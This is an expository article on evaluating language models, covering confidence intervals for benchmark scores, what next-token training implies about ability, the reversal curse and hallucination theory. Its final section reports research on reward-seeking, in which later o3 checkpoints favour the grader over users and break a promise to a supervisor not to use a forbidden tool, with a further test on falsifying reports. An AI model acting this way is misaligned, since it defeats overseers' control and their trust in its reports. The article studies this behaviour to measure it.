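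Running each item several times also reduces the uncertainty, but only the part that comes from randomness in the model's answers. The rest comes from which items the tester happened to draw. With n items and K answers to each, the variance (the square of the standard error) is (V<sub>items</sub> + V<sub>answers</sub>/K) / n. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second answer to each item cuts the variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The tester should average the answers to each item before calculating the standard error, because treating four answers to 500 items as 2,000 independent results would make the interval too narrow.

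Some testers instead set the model to always pick its most probable token, which removes most of the randomness. Miller advises against this unless that setting is under study, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between items.

### Comparing two models

Suppose model A gets 400 of the 500 items right (80%) and model B gets 385 (77%). If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +8 points, so A's lead could easily be due to chance.

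A paired comparison looks at the difference between the models on each item. Suppose both models are right on 375 items, only A is right on 25, and only B on 10. The items on which they agree contribute no difference, and the standard error falls to about 1.2 points. The interval is now roughly 0.7 to 5.3, which is fairly good evidence that A is better on items of this kind. Pairing helps because models tend to get the same items wrong. It requires no extra testing if the tester has kept the result for every item, which is a good reason to publish those results along with the totals. The software has to keep the pairs together, though. Li and colleagues warn that resampling the two sets of results separately makes the interval too wide.

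It is best to calculate how many items a comparison needs before running it. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a test needs about 969 independent items to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. With 198 items and one answer to each, the smallest difference the test could detect that reliably is 13.2 points. Ten answers to each item would lower this to 7.5 points, still far larger than most leads that developers announce.

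## What next-token training implies about ability

A precise score still doesn't show how a model got its answers, so people often argue from its training objective instead. Two such arguments leave out steps. One is that a model that predicts text really well must understand it, because nobody could predict that well without understanding. The other is that a program built to guess the next word cannot plan or reason.

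### The log loss

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the last token, number T:

P(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>T</sub>) = P(x<sub>1</sub>) × P(x<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(x<sub>T</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>T−1</sub>)

A model that assigns a probability to each next token therefore assigns one to every possible text. During pretraining, its loss at each point in a real text is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if q is 1, about 0.69 if q is 0.5, and about 4.6 if q is 0.01. Training tries to reduce the average over all tokens:

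L = −(1/T) Σ ln q(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>)

The unit is the nat (a bit, if the logarithm has base 2). Even a perfect model cannot bring the average to zero, because writers have choices. Suppose they continue "The cat sat on the" with "mat" half the time and "sofa" the other half. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693, and no model can do better. This minimum is the entropy of the next token. A model that gives "mat" 0.8 and "sofa" 0.2 has an average loss of 0.916, and the extra 0.223 is its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution. If p is the true probability of each possible token,

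expected loss = Σ p ln(1/p) + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first sum is the entropy, which the model cannot change. The second is the divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p for every token. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out that the entropy also depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor can use, and that extra context never increases it.

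Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use this split to explain why a small drop in loss can come with a large change in what a model can do. They start from a formula that other researchers fitted to a family of models called Chinchilla, with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/D<sup>0.28</sup>

The 1.61 is an estimate of the text's entropy, and the rest of the loss is divergence. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss is about 1.86. If both numbers grow tenfold, it falls to 1.73. The total drops by only 7%, but the divergence halves, from 0.25 to 0.12. The 1.61 is an extrapolation for one training method and one way of splitting text into tokens. Arora and Goyal add that nobody can separate entropy from divergence using the text alone, because that would require knowing how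 people might have continued each passage.

### From low loss to an ability

The argument that good prediction requires ability is easiest to check for addition:

1. People write many sums with their answers, and the token after "23 + 34 =" is nearly always "57".
2. The loss is as low as possible only if the model's probabilities match the true ones after every opening that occurs in the text.
3. A model with the lowest possible loss therefore gives nearly all its probability to "57" here, and to the right answer after every other sum that people write.
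4. There are far too many such sums to store, so the model must be calculating.
5. A system that calculates the answers to all these sums can add.

The first three steps are sound, except for the word "nearly". If people got 5% of some kind of sum wrong, the ideal predictor would reproduce their wrong answers 5% of the time. From step 4 on, the argument depends on a system that has limited memory and also reaches the lowest possible loss, and training does not guarantee one. A real network has too little room to store every sum, but it doesn't reach the lowest possible loss. The ideal predictor does reach it, but nothing in its definition limits its memory, so it could use an endless table. The argument also implies nothing about sums that nobody writes.

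Arora and Goyal try to extend the argument to trained models. One of their examples is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader is sure that "they" means the councilmen. If a model is asked who feared violence and gives each group a 50% chance, its loss on the answer is 0.69, and all of it is divergence. Ambiguous pronouns are common, so a model that could not resolve them would also predict badly in many ordinary passages. Reducing the divergence should tend to remove such mistakes.

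They then assume that a model's errors on multiple-choice questions like this one closely track its divergence on ordinary text. Using this and some assumptions about how texts draw on skills, they prove that models get better at combinations of skills almost as fast as at single skills. With 10,000 skills, there are more than 400 trillion combinations of four. Olmo 3's pretraining text had up to 5.9 trillion tokens, so a model that handled even a tenth of those combinations would be handling some that were not in its training text. This is a serious argument against the view that models only repeat what they have read. But much of the argument depends on the assumption about questions, which concerns average errors, and an average can hide a complete failure at one skill.

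### One ability in the average

Suppose the answers to addition problems make up one token in 100,000, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls by about 2.2 nats, from 2.303 to 0.105. Its average loss over all text falls by 2.2/100,000, or about 0.00002 nats. The tenfold growth in the Chinchilla example reduced the average by more than 5,000 times as much. A model could therefore get much better at addition without a noticeable change in its average loss, and the average could also fall a long way while its addition stayed the same.

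The average divergence would have to be below about 0.000001 nats for a tester to infer from it alone that the model typically assigns right answers a probability of at least 90%. In the Chinchilla example, it was 0.25 nats. Measuring the loss only on the answers to sums would avoid this problem, but that would already be a test of addition.

In *Some intuitions about large language models*, the AI researcher Jason Wei similarly describes next-word prediction as a huge number of tasks learned at once. Completing "The capital of Denmark is" tests knowledge, and completing "3 + 8 + 4 =" tests arithmetic. The total loss is a weighted average of the losses on all these tasks. If it falls from 4 to 3, the model may have improved a lot at mathematics but not at all at grammar, because its grammar was already perfect.

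### Loss and benchmark scores

Loss is still a good guide to ability across many models and tasks. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. It measured loss in bits per character, which allows comparisons between models that split text into different tokens. Average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as this loss fell. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) found a logarithmic relationship for programming instead.

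The relation is less regular for single tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, went up and down, jumped, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The text used to measure the loss also mattered. On CoQA, a question-answering test, one collection of training text looked better than another when the team measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

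*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports more encouraging results from predicting benchmark scores directly from the amount of training, rather than through the loss. In 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, this worked well on several popular benchmarks. Both results may be right, since twelve well-known benchmarks are a narrower and probably more predictable set than 46 assorted tasks.

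Training data explains part of the irregularity. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the pretraining text largely determines how loss on one kind of text relates to loss on another or on a task, while the size and design of the model matter little. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on this and assumes that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same abilities. This assumption is useful to a developer choosing between two designs, but much less so for comparing models from different companies, which train on different and mostly private data.

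### Errors that add up

The best-known argument that next-token prediction limits ability is that errors accumulate in long answers. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of no error in 200 tokens is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or 13.4%, and it approaches zero as the text gets longer. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, popularised this argument in 2023.

The calculation treats errors as independent, equally likely at every token, and never corrected. It also treats any departure from a single right response as a mistake. That is roughly correct for the Tower of Hanoi, but an essay can continue in many acceptable ways.

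Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that tokens differ greatly in importance. They cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. If k of n tokens are key tokens like these, they put the chance of a correct text at about (1 − e<sub>key</sub>)<sup>k</sup> × (1 − e<sub>non</sub>)<sup>n−k</sup>, where e<sub>key</sub> is the error rate on key tokens and e<sub>non</sub> is the error rate on the rest. If 18 of 200 tokens are key, and the error rate is 1% on those and zero on the rest, the chance of at least one error is only 17%.

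But that example has fewer errors in total. If there were still an average of two errors per 200 tokens, and all of them fell on the 18 key tokens, each key token would have an 11% error rate, and the chance of at least one error would be about 88%. The different weights help with long texts only if key tokens become rarer as a text grows. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that they do, but acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula together on one benchmark.

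Errors are not independent either, which can make overall accuracy better or worse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that larger models are just as prone as smaller ones to make more mistakes after their own earlier ones, but that step-by-step reasoning reduces the problem. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) restates the pessimistic view that a model cannot take back an early error, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning. The wrong token does stay in the text, but the model can still write "that was wrong" and start again. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that reliably fix an error when the prompt attributes it to somebody else but miss the same error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" removed 89.3% of this blind spot, so much of the failure came from not starting to check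 rather than from being unable to recognise the mistake.

### Training on correct beginnings

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that compounding errors arise when a trained model generates text. The model might have learned a good plan but made a mistake while carrying it out, in which case software that checks each step and backtracks could correct it. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a different failure, in which the model never learns the plan.

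The cause is teacher forcing, a feature of pretraining. When the model learns to predict the fifth token of an answer, it receives the four correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones. In some tasks, those tokens reveal the rest of the answer.

Their example is a map in which several separate paths start from one point. Suppose one path runs 7, 3, 12, 5 and another runs 7, 9, 4, 8. The model receives the links in random order (such as "4 to 8" and "7 to 3") and has to write the path from 7 to 8. The only difficult choice is the first step, to 3 or to 9. Working backwards from 8 makes that choice easy, since only 4 leads to 8 and only 9 leads to 4.

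In training, though, the model is given the correct 9 when it learns to predict 4. It can look up the link that starts at 9 without using the destination. Once it learns this shortcut, the later steps no longer train it to trace a path backwards. Only the first step still requires that, and one token is too little guidance for learning the whole procedure.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 such maps each and tested them on new maps of the same shape. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019:

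| Map | Random guess | Standard training | Correct tokens hidden | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 points | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 points | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 points | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 2 paths of 20 points | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The model trained the standard way did no better than guessing. When given a random first step, it followed that path to its end almost every time, even if the path led to the wrong place, as it would if it were using the shortcut. Hiding the correct tokens during training removed the shortcut, and the model then solved the shorter maps. Smaller models trained this way failed on nearly all the maps. Writing the path backwards made every step a simple lookup, so the network was clearly capable of the procedure. A tester who saw only the second column of scores could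 easily have concluded that the network was incapable of it.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, shows that small changes make the task learnable with ordinary next-token prediction. Small models succeeded when trained on maps of mixed sizes, when some of the earlier tokens were masked, or when the destination was sometimes a point partway along a path. Frydenlund argues that these changes work because they give the model practice on shorter pieces of the problem, and that stopping the shortcut is not essential. These results refute the claim that next-token training cannot teach the task, but none of the methods worked well on larger maps, so the paper does not show that next-token training teaches such tasks efficiently.

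*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the task a "minimal textbook adversarial example", meaning a case designed to make a method fail. The task shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the failure also affects story-writing, where an author has to know the ending before planting clues, but they did not test this or try very large models. Researchers have also tried changing the training objective. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that models trained to predict several tokens ahead succeeded on the map task. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that such methods still failed on some maps, and that training a model to predict its own next internal state worked on every map tested.

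### What models learn first

Neither argument describes what a network learns on the way to a low loss. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 saved versions of models from different points in pretraining. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and used three different network designs. For each version, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to words in ordinary sentences with three simple predictors:

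- how common the word is;
- how often it follows the previous four words in the training text, as "day" follows "the end of the" (its 5-gram probability);
- how close its meaning is to that of the words before it.

Early in training, the models' predictions moved towards plain word frequency. Then the influence of frequency fell and that of the five-word patterns rose, until both levelled off. Every kind of model followed this order. When the influence of frequency peaked, the three predictors together accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' probabilities. Their share then fell, most in the largest models, but stayed above 50%.

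Much of the early fall in loss therefore comes from patterns that need no reasoning. The larger models began to do better than the smaller ones on standard benchmarks in the last phase, when simple patterns explained less of their behaviour. Even then, the models gave common words too much probability, which fits GPT-4's trouble decoding improbable sentences.

The figures show how much two sets of predictions agree, which is weak evidence about how the model makes its predictions. A model that could add would give "4" a high probability after "2 + 2 =", and so would a table of five-word patterns. The 50% therefore does not mean that half of what a model does is pattern-matching. The largest model in the study is also small by current standards.

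### What rewards change

The first stage of post-training usually keeps the log loss and applies it to chosen examples of good responses. Reinforcement learning replaces the objective. If R(x, y) is the reward for a complete response y to a prompt x, training adjusts the parameters to increase the average reward:

J = E[R(x, y)], with y drawn from the model's own probabilities

This formula does not include a correct next token, so a low log loss is no longer the goal, and the argument from ideal prediction no longer describes what the training favours. Suppose that 30% of the answers people write to some question are wrong. A perfect predictor would give wrong answers 30% of the time, whereas a model that maximised a reward for correct answers would never give one.

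The two arguments against next-token prediction are also somewhat weaker when a model is trained with rewards on its own text. Such a model can earn a reward by noticing and correcting its mistakes. In the map task, a reward for reaching the right destination would depend on the first step, and the model would have no correct path to copy. A model that guessed between two paths would earn the reward half the time, so training would have successful attempts to reinforce. But if a model never succeeds at a task, rewarding only success teaches it nothing.

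A program that rewards a model based only on its final number also rewards right answers that come from bad reasoning. Pretraining also still affects the final model, which may be why OpenAI's o1 still had trouble decoding improbable sentences.

### "It only predicts the next token"

Next-token prediction accurately describes pretraining and the way most chatbots produce text, but not reward-based training. Even where the description is accurate, it rules out very little about what a model can do. By the chain rule, a next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts, including the distribution of proofs that a great mathematician would write. A model that produces one token at a time may still plan further ahead, as a person who speaks one word at a time can, and finding out whether it does requires evidence from inside the model.

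The objective alone also cannot explain why models trained on it differ. Jason Wei describes an experiment that reversed the labels on the examples in a prompt, so that "positive" meant negative. Large models followed the reversed labels, while small ones were hardly affected. Both had been trained to predict the next word, with no explicit objective of learning from examples in a prompt. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical account in which this ability comes from generalising across texts and topics, and depends on the training data and how training proceeds as well as on the objective.

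Knowing that a model was trained to predict text isn't enough to conclude that it can or can't add. Either conclusion needs evidence about whether this network learned a method for calculating. The training objective is more useful for choosing test items. It suggests comparing common sums with rare ones of equal difficulty, and including problems whose first step depends on the last.

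## Testing for the influence of the training objective

The claim that next-token prediction shapes what language models can do is hard to dispute and just as hard to test, because almost any pattern of successes and failures would fit it. A prediction about particular items is more useful. For example, if the training objective affects how a model handles other tasks, the model should decode a secret message less accurately when the message is an unusual sentence, even though the decoding rule is the same for every sentence. A tester can check this prediction, which could easily have turned out to be false.

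### Three predictions

In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues gave 11 tasks to five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3, Google's Gemini 1.0 and Meta's Llama 3. (Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it.) Their approach, which they call teleological after the Greek word for a goal, starts from the problem that a system developed to solve. For these models, the problem was to predict the next word of internet text using a neural network. They then look for tasks that this history might make harder. They compare such difficulties to human back pain, which biologists partly attribute to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

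Tests designed for people can miss such weaknesses. Somebody who decodes one message by moving every letter back 13 places has presumably understood the rule, and could do the same with another sentence or with a shift of 12. A tester would have no reason to check this in a person, but McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would differ in three ways:

- They should be more accurate when the correct output is probable text.
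- They should be more accurate on a common task than on a rare one that is no more complex.
- They should sometimes be more accurate when the input is probable text, but mainly on tasks that depend on having met that particular input before.

The predictions cover deterministic tasks, in which a rule fixes a single correct answer and probability should be irrelevant.

### Why a probable wrong answer can win

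McCoy and colleagues derive the predictions from Bayes' rule, which combines evidence with prior expectations. One of GPT-4's mistakes in decoding the rot-13 cipher illustrates the rule. The hidden sentence was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons," but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". The two words differ by only one letter in the cipher, where "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq".

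Suppose that a model reads the coded letters imperfectly, and that they favour "chanted" by 20 to 1. Suppose also that "changed" is 100 times as common in sentences like this. Bayes' rule multiplies the two ratios:

(20 / 1) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 5

The wrong word is now five times as probable as the right one, so the right one has a probability of only 17%. If the two words had been equally common, the same evidence would have given the right one 95%. The handicap shrinks as the evidence gets stronger:

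| Evidence for the right word | Probability if both words are equally common | Probability if the wrong word is 100 times as common |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 95% | 17% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 99% |

A perfect decoder would have infinitely strong evidence, so the prior would not matter. A neural network's estimates are rarely that certain, and they should be least certain for tasks the model has seldom seen, so how common a task is should matter too. The argument requires only that the network behave roughly like a good statistical predictor, not that it carry out this calculation.

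### Changing the probability but not the task

To test the first prediction, McCoy and colleagues used three groups of sentences that differed in probability but took the same steps per letter to decode. They took the most probable sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the middle group, they had another language model replace some words with unlikely ones that kept the sentence grammatical ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). For the least probable group, they shuffled all but the first and last words of the middle group's sentences. The statistical analysis also allowed for differences in length.

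To test how a task's frequency affects performance, "Embers of Autoregression" paired common tasks with similar but rarer ones. In one pair, the model had to calculate either (9/5)x + 32, which appears often on the internet because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, or (7/5)x + 31, which has no special use. In another, it had to sort words into alphabetical order or into reverse alphabetical order, which is an estimated 150 times rarer in web text. A third comparison used versions of Pig Latin, a children's code, that treat most words identically but add different syllables to words beginning with a vowel, so that "and" becomes "andway" or "andhay".

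These were some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy when probable or common | Accuracy when improbable or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Output | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | Output | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Output | 83% | 2% |
| Encode in rot-13 | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |

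The probability of the output had a statistically significant effect in all but two combinations of model and task. The exceptions were Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, where it scored 0% throughout and so could not do worse, and Claude 3 on forming acronyms. As predicted, the probability of the input usually mattered little. This makes the evidence more convincing, because an account that predicted an effect everywhere would have been wrong. The one large effect of input probability was on giving public figures' birthdays, which nobody can work out from a name.

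GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages correctly at the three common shifts, 1, 3 and 13, and fewer than 3% at every other shift. Some other difference in difficulty seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Rot-13 does have a real advantage over a shift of 12. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forward gives the same result as moving 13 places back, and a model that goes in the wrong direction still gets the right answer. But shifts of 1 and 3 don't have this advantage, and it is hard to see why a shift of 2 would be harder than a shift of 3, except that people rarely use it.

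GPT-4's wrong answers tended to be more probable sentences than the correct ones. Difficulty alone might have produced garbled letters instead. Given a message with a shift of 10 about a doctor who founded a university, GPT-4 answered with "To be or not to be". Bayes' rule predicts this kind of error when the evidence is so weak that the answer depends almost entirely on the prior.

McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the same items, so the results do not show that the models are unlike humans, who also do better at familiar tasks. The results also do not single out next-token prediction as the cause, because McCoy and colleagues expect the same sensitivity to probable text in any system that models the distribution of text, and the same sensitivity to common tasks in any system that learns from statistics.

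### When scores are too high to show a difference

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was a good test of how far the effects would persist, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* reports that the probability of the output still made a large difference. How common the task was did not seem to matter at first. On five pairs of tasks, including sorting, acronyms and linear functions, o1 did about as well on the rare version as on the common one.

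But o1 also got nearly everything right on some of these tasks, and a test cannot detect a difference between two scores that are both close to 100% (a ceiling effect). Suppose a model makes mistakes on 0.1% of common items and 1% of rare ones. With 100 items of each, it would get all 200 right about a third of the time.

The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. In the sorting task, every word in a list began with "i", so o1 had to compare later letters. It sorted these lists into alphabetical order substantially more accurately than into reverse order. In the cipher task, o1 decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the hidden sentence was probable, but did worse with 12 than with 13 when the sentence was less probable.

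They also counted the tokens o1 used before answering, which can show that one task is harder than another even when accuracy is similar. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters. The pair of cipher tasks showed a similar difference in tokens, and the other three pairs showed almost none.

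Supporters of a bad theory can also blame every missing difference on a ceiling effect, saying the items were too easy. To prevent this, a tester should decide in advance how hard the items need to be, for instance hard enough for the model to fail a quarter of them. If the model still does no worse on the rare version at that level, the prediction has failed for that task.

### What remains in newer models

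*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, decoded at most 36% of natural-text messages exactly at a shift of 12. In another item, the hidden text was the nonsense "rakibo zlmqwe", and GPT-4o turned the first word into "ranker", an English word. A preference for probable output would produce this kind of error, but this is only one example, and GPT-4o decoded the second word correctly.

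Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, measured such preferences more directly by giving small models random strings of letters and asking which shift had produced them. The strings contained no hidden message, so there was no reason to favour any shift, but all three models had clear favourites. Google's Gemma 3 models strongly preferred a few small shifts, perhaps because Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, while Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its probabilities more widely. This supports the idea that models have prior preferences on a deterministic task, but fits less well with the idea that those preferences simply reflect how often each shift appears on the internet, where 13 is by far the most common.

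The evidence that training a model to reason does not remove the effect therefore comes mainly from o1. These studies do not show how large the effect is in the leading models of late 2026, and the figures for GPT-4 should not be used to describe them. Measuring it would require repeating the comparison with items hard enough for those models, and without letting them run code, because a short program decodes every shift equally well.

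### Facts learned in one direction

The training objective might also lead a model to learn a fact in one direction only. When a model trains on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*," the log loss rewards it for predicting the film after the name, but not the name after the film. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this failure with facts about invented people.

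They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 such facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings. They also included other facts in both orders to help the model generalise.

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model might have learned the reversed facts without being able to state them. Berglund and colleagues therefore also checked the probability the model gave to the correct name after a description. It was no higher than the probability for a random name from the training set.

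GPT-4 could name a parent of a real celebrity 79% of the time. When asked about those same parents, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This comparison is less conclusive than the one with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and the company may have trained the model not to reveal information about private individuals. Llama models without such training showed the same pattern, which makes the privacy explanation less likely.

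These models fail to reverse a fact they must recall from training, but GPT-4 can easily reverse one that is in the prompt. Claims about logical ability and claims about stored knowledge therefore need different tests.

Several replies have tested whether the failure goes away under different training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept next-token prediction but also trained on reversed text, leaving names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

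Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models with masking, in which the model has to fill in hidden parts of a sentence and can use the words on both sides. On three sets of invented facts, this raised accuracy on reversed questions from about zero to between 17% and 100%, depending on the facts and the method. When they repeated the training without ever hiding the name that the reversed question would ask for, accuracy fell back to 0% on all three sets. The models evidently needed practice at predicting that name from the rest of the fact.

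That practice is only part of the explanation. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out that filling the gap in "___ is B" still differs from filling it in "B is ___", because B comes after the gap in one case and before it in the other. They prove that in a simplified one-layer network, the stored link from B to A does not depend on their positions, so practice with one sentence can help with the other. The architecture therefore matters as well as the objective, which the teleological method allows.

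### Facts seen only once

A model can work out facts that follow from a rule, but it can only guess at arbitrary facts it has not seen, such as birthdays. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a prediction about how often these guesses will produce hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear exactly once, a model that has only gone through pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

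The reasoning starts from Alan Turing's finding that the share of a sample made up of things seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of the birthdays appeared only once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be unfamiliar. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, where its probabilities match how often things happen. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has not seen. But it cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so almost all of that probability goes to false statements.

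For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this bound, s is the share of training examples whose question appears in no other example, m is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. If s is 20%, each person has 364 wrong dates, and there are 100 million examples, the second and third terms add up to about 2 percentage points. The error rate must then be at least 18% minus δ.

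The last term allows a model to avoid the bound. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it is badly calibrated. The prediction therefore applies to models straight after pretraining, and post-training can reduce the errors. Any method of fitting the distribution of text, not just predicting one word at a time, would lead to the same result.

The theory also implies that some errors have other causes. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), suggests that few article titles appear only once in a large body of training text, since other articles cite them. Statistical necessity therefore does not explain why models invent references.

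Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller increase is consistent with the theory because the models also became less well calibrated. Fine-tuned language models showed a similar relationship. Deliberately making the models overconfident about some facts, by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, reduced hallucination by up to 40%. The experiments are good evidence that the frequency of facts affects hallucination, but the data, which were facts about films and invented biographies, are much tidier than web text.

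Kalai and colleagues give a separate explanation for why hallucinations survive post-training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing cannot lower a model's score under that rule, so a developer who trains for high scores will tend to get a model that guesses. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence level stated to the model along with the penalty. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and answering with 80% confidence loses one point on average.

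### Testing the influence of rewards

In reinforcement learning, the program or model that scores the attempts (the grader) may reward something other than what users or developers want, as a benchmark does when it rewards guessing. Training might therefore produce a model that does whatever it expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and predicts that it will increase as reward training continues.

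Ordinary tests cannot detect it, because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants, and both aims then lead to the same behaviour. The team needed cases where the two conflict. Simply describing a conflict in the prompt works badly, since a model may disbelieve the description or recognise it as a test. They instead wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and fine-tuned two copies of a model on them:

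1. One copy learned from documents in which the grader prefers a certain way of writing code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. The other learned from documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. The team gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often they wrote code in each way.

A model that follows the grader should shift its style toward the grader's preference between the two copies. The documents described only what people or graders wanted, never what AI models did, so that a model could not pass by imitating described behavior. The preferences also had to conflict, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

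To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The team attributes this error to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. Even so, the error makes the method's absolute results less trustworthy than the changes it measures between versions of one model.

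The main experiment measured such changes using four saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different points in a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. Conflicts that did not involve the grader showed little change. If later versions were just better at absorbing the documents, the documents' effect should have grown in those conflicts too.

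The team then used a conflict with higher stakes. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task it could complete only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Promises broken when the preferences are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

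The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Nearly all of the late version's gap came from the other copy, which became much more honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading the documents as after, so the 87% does not mean that they taught it to lie. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

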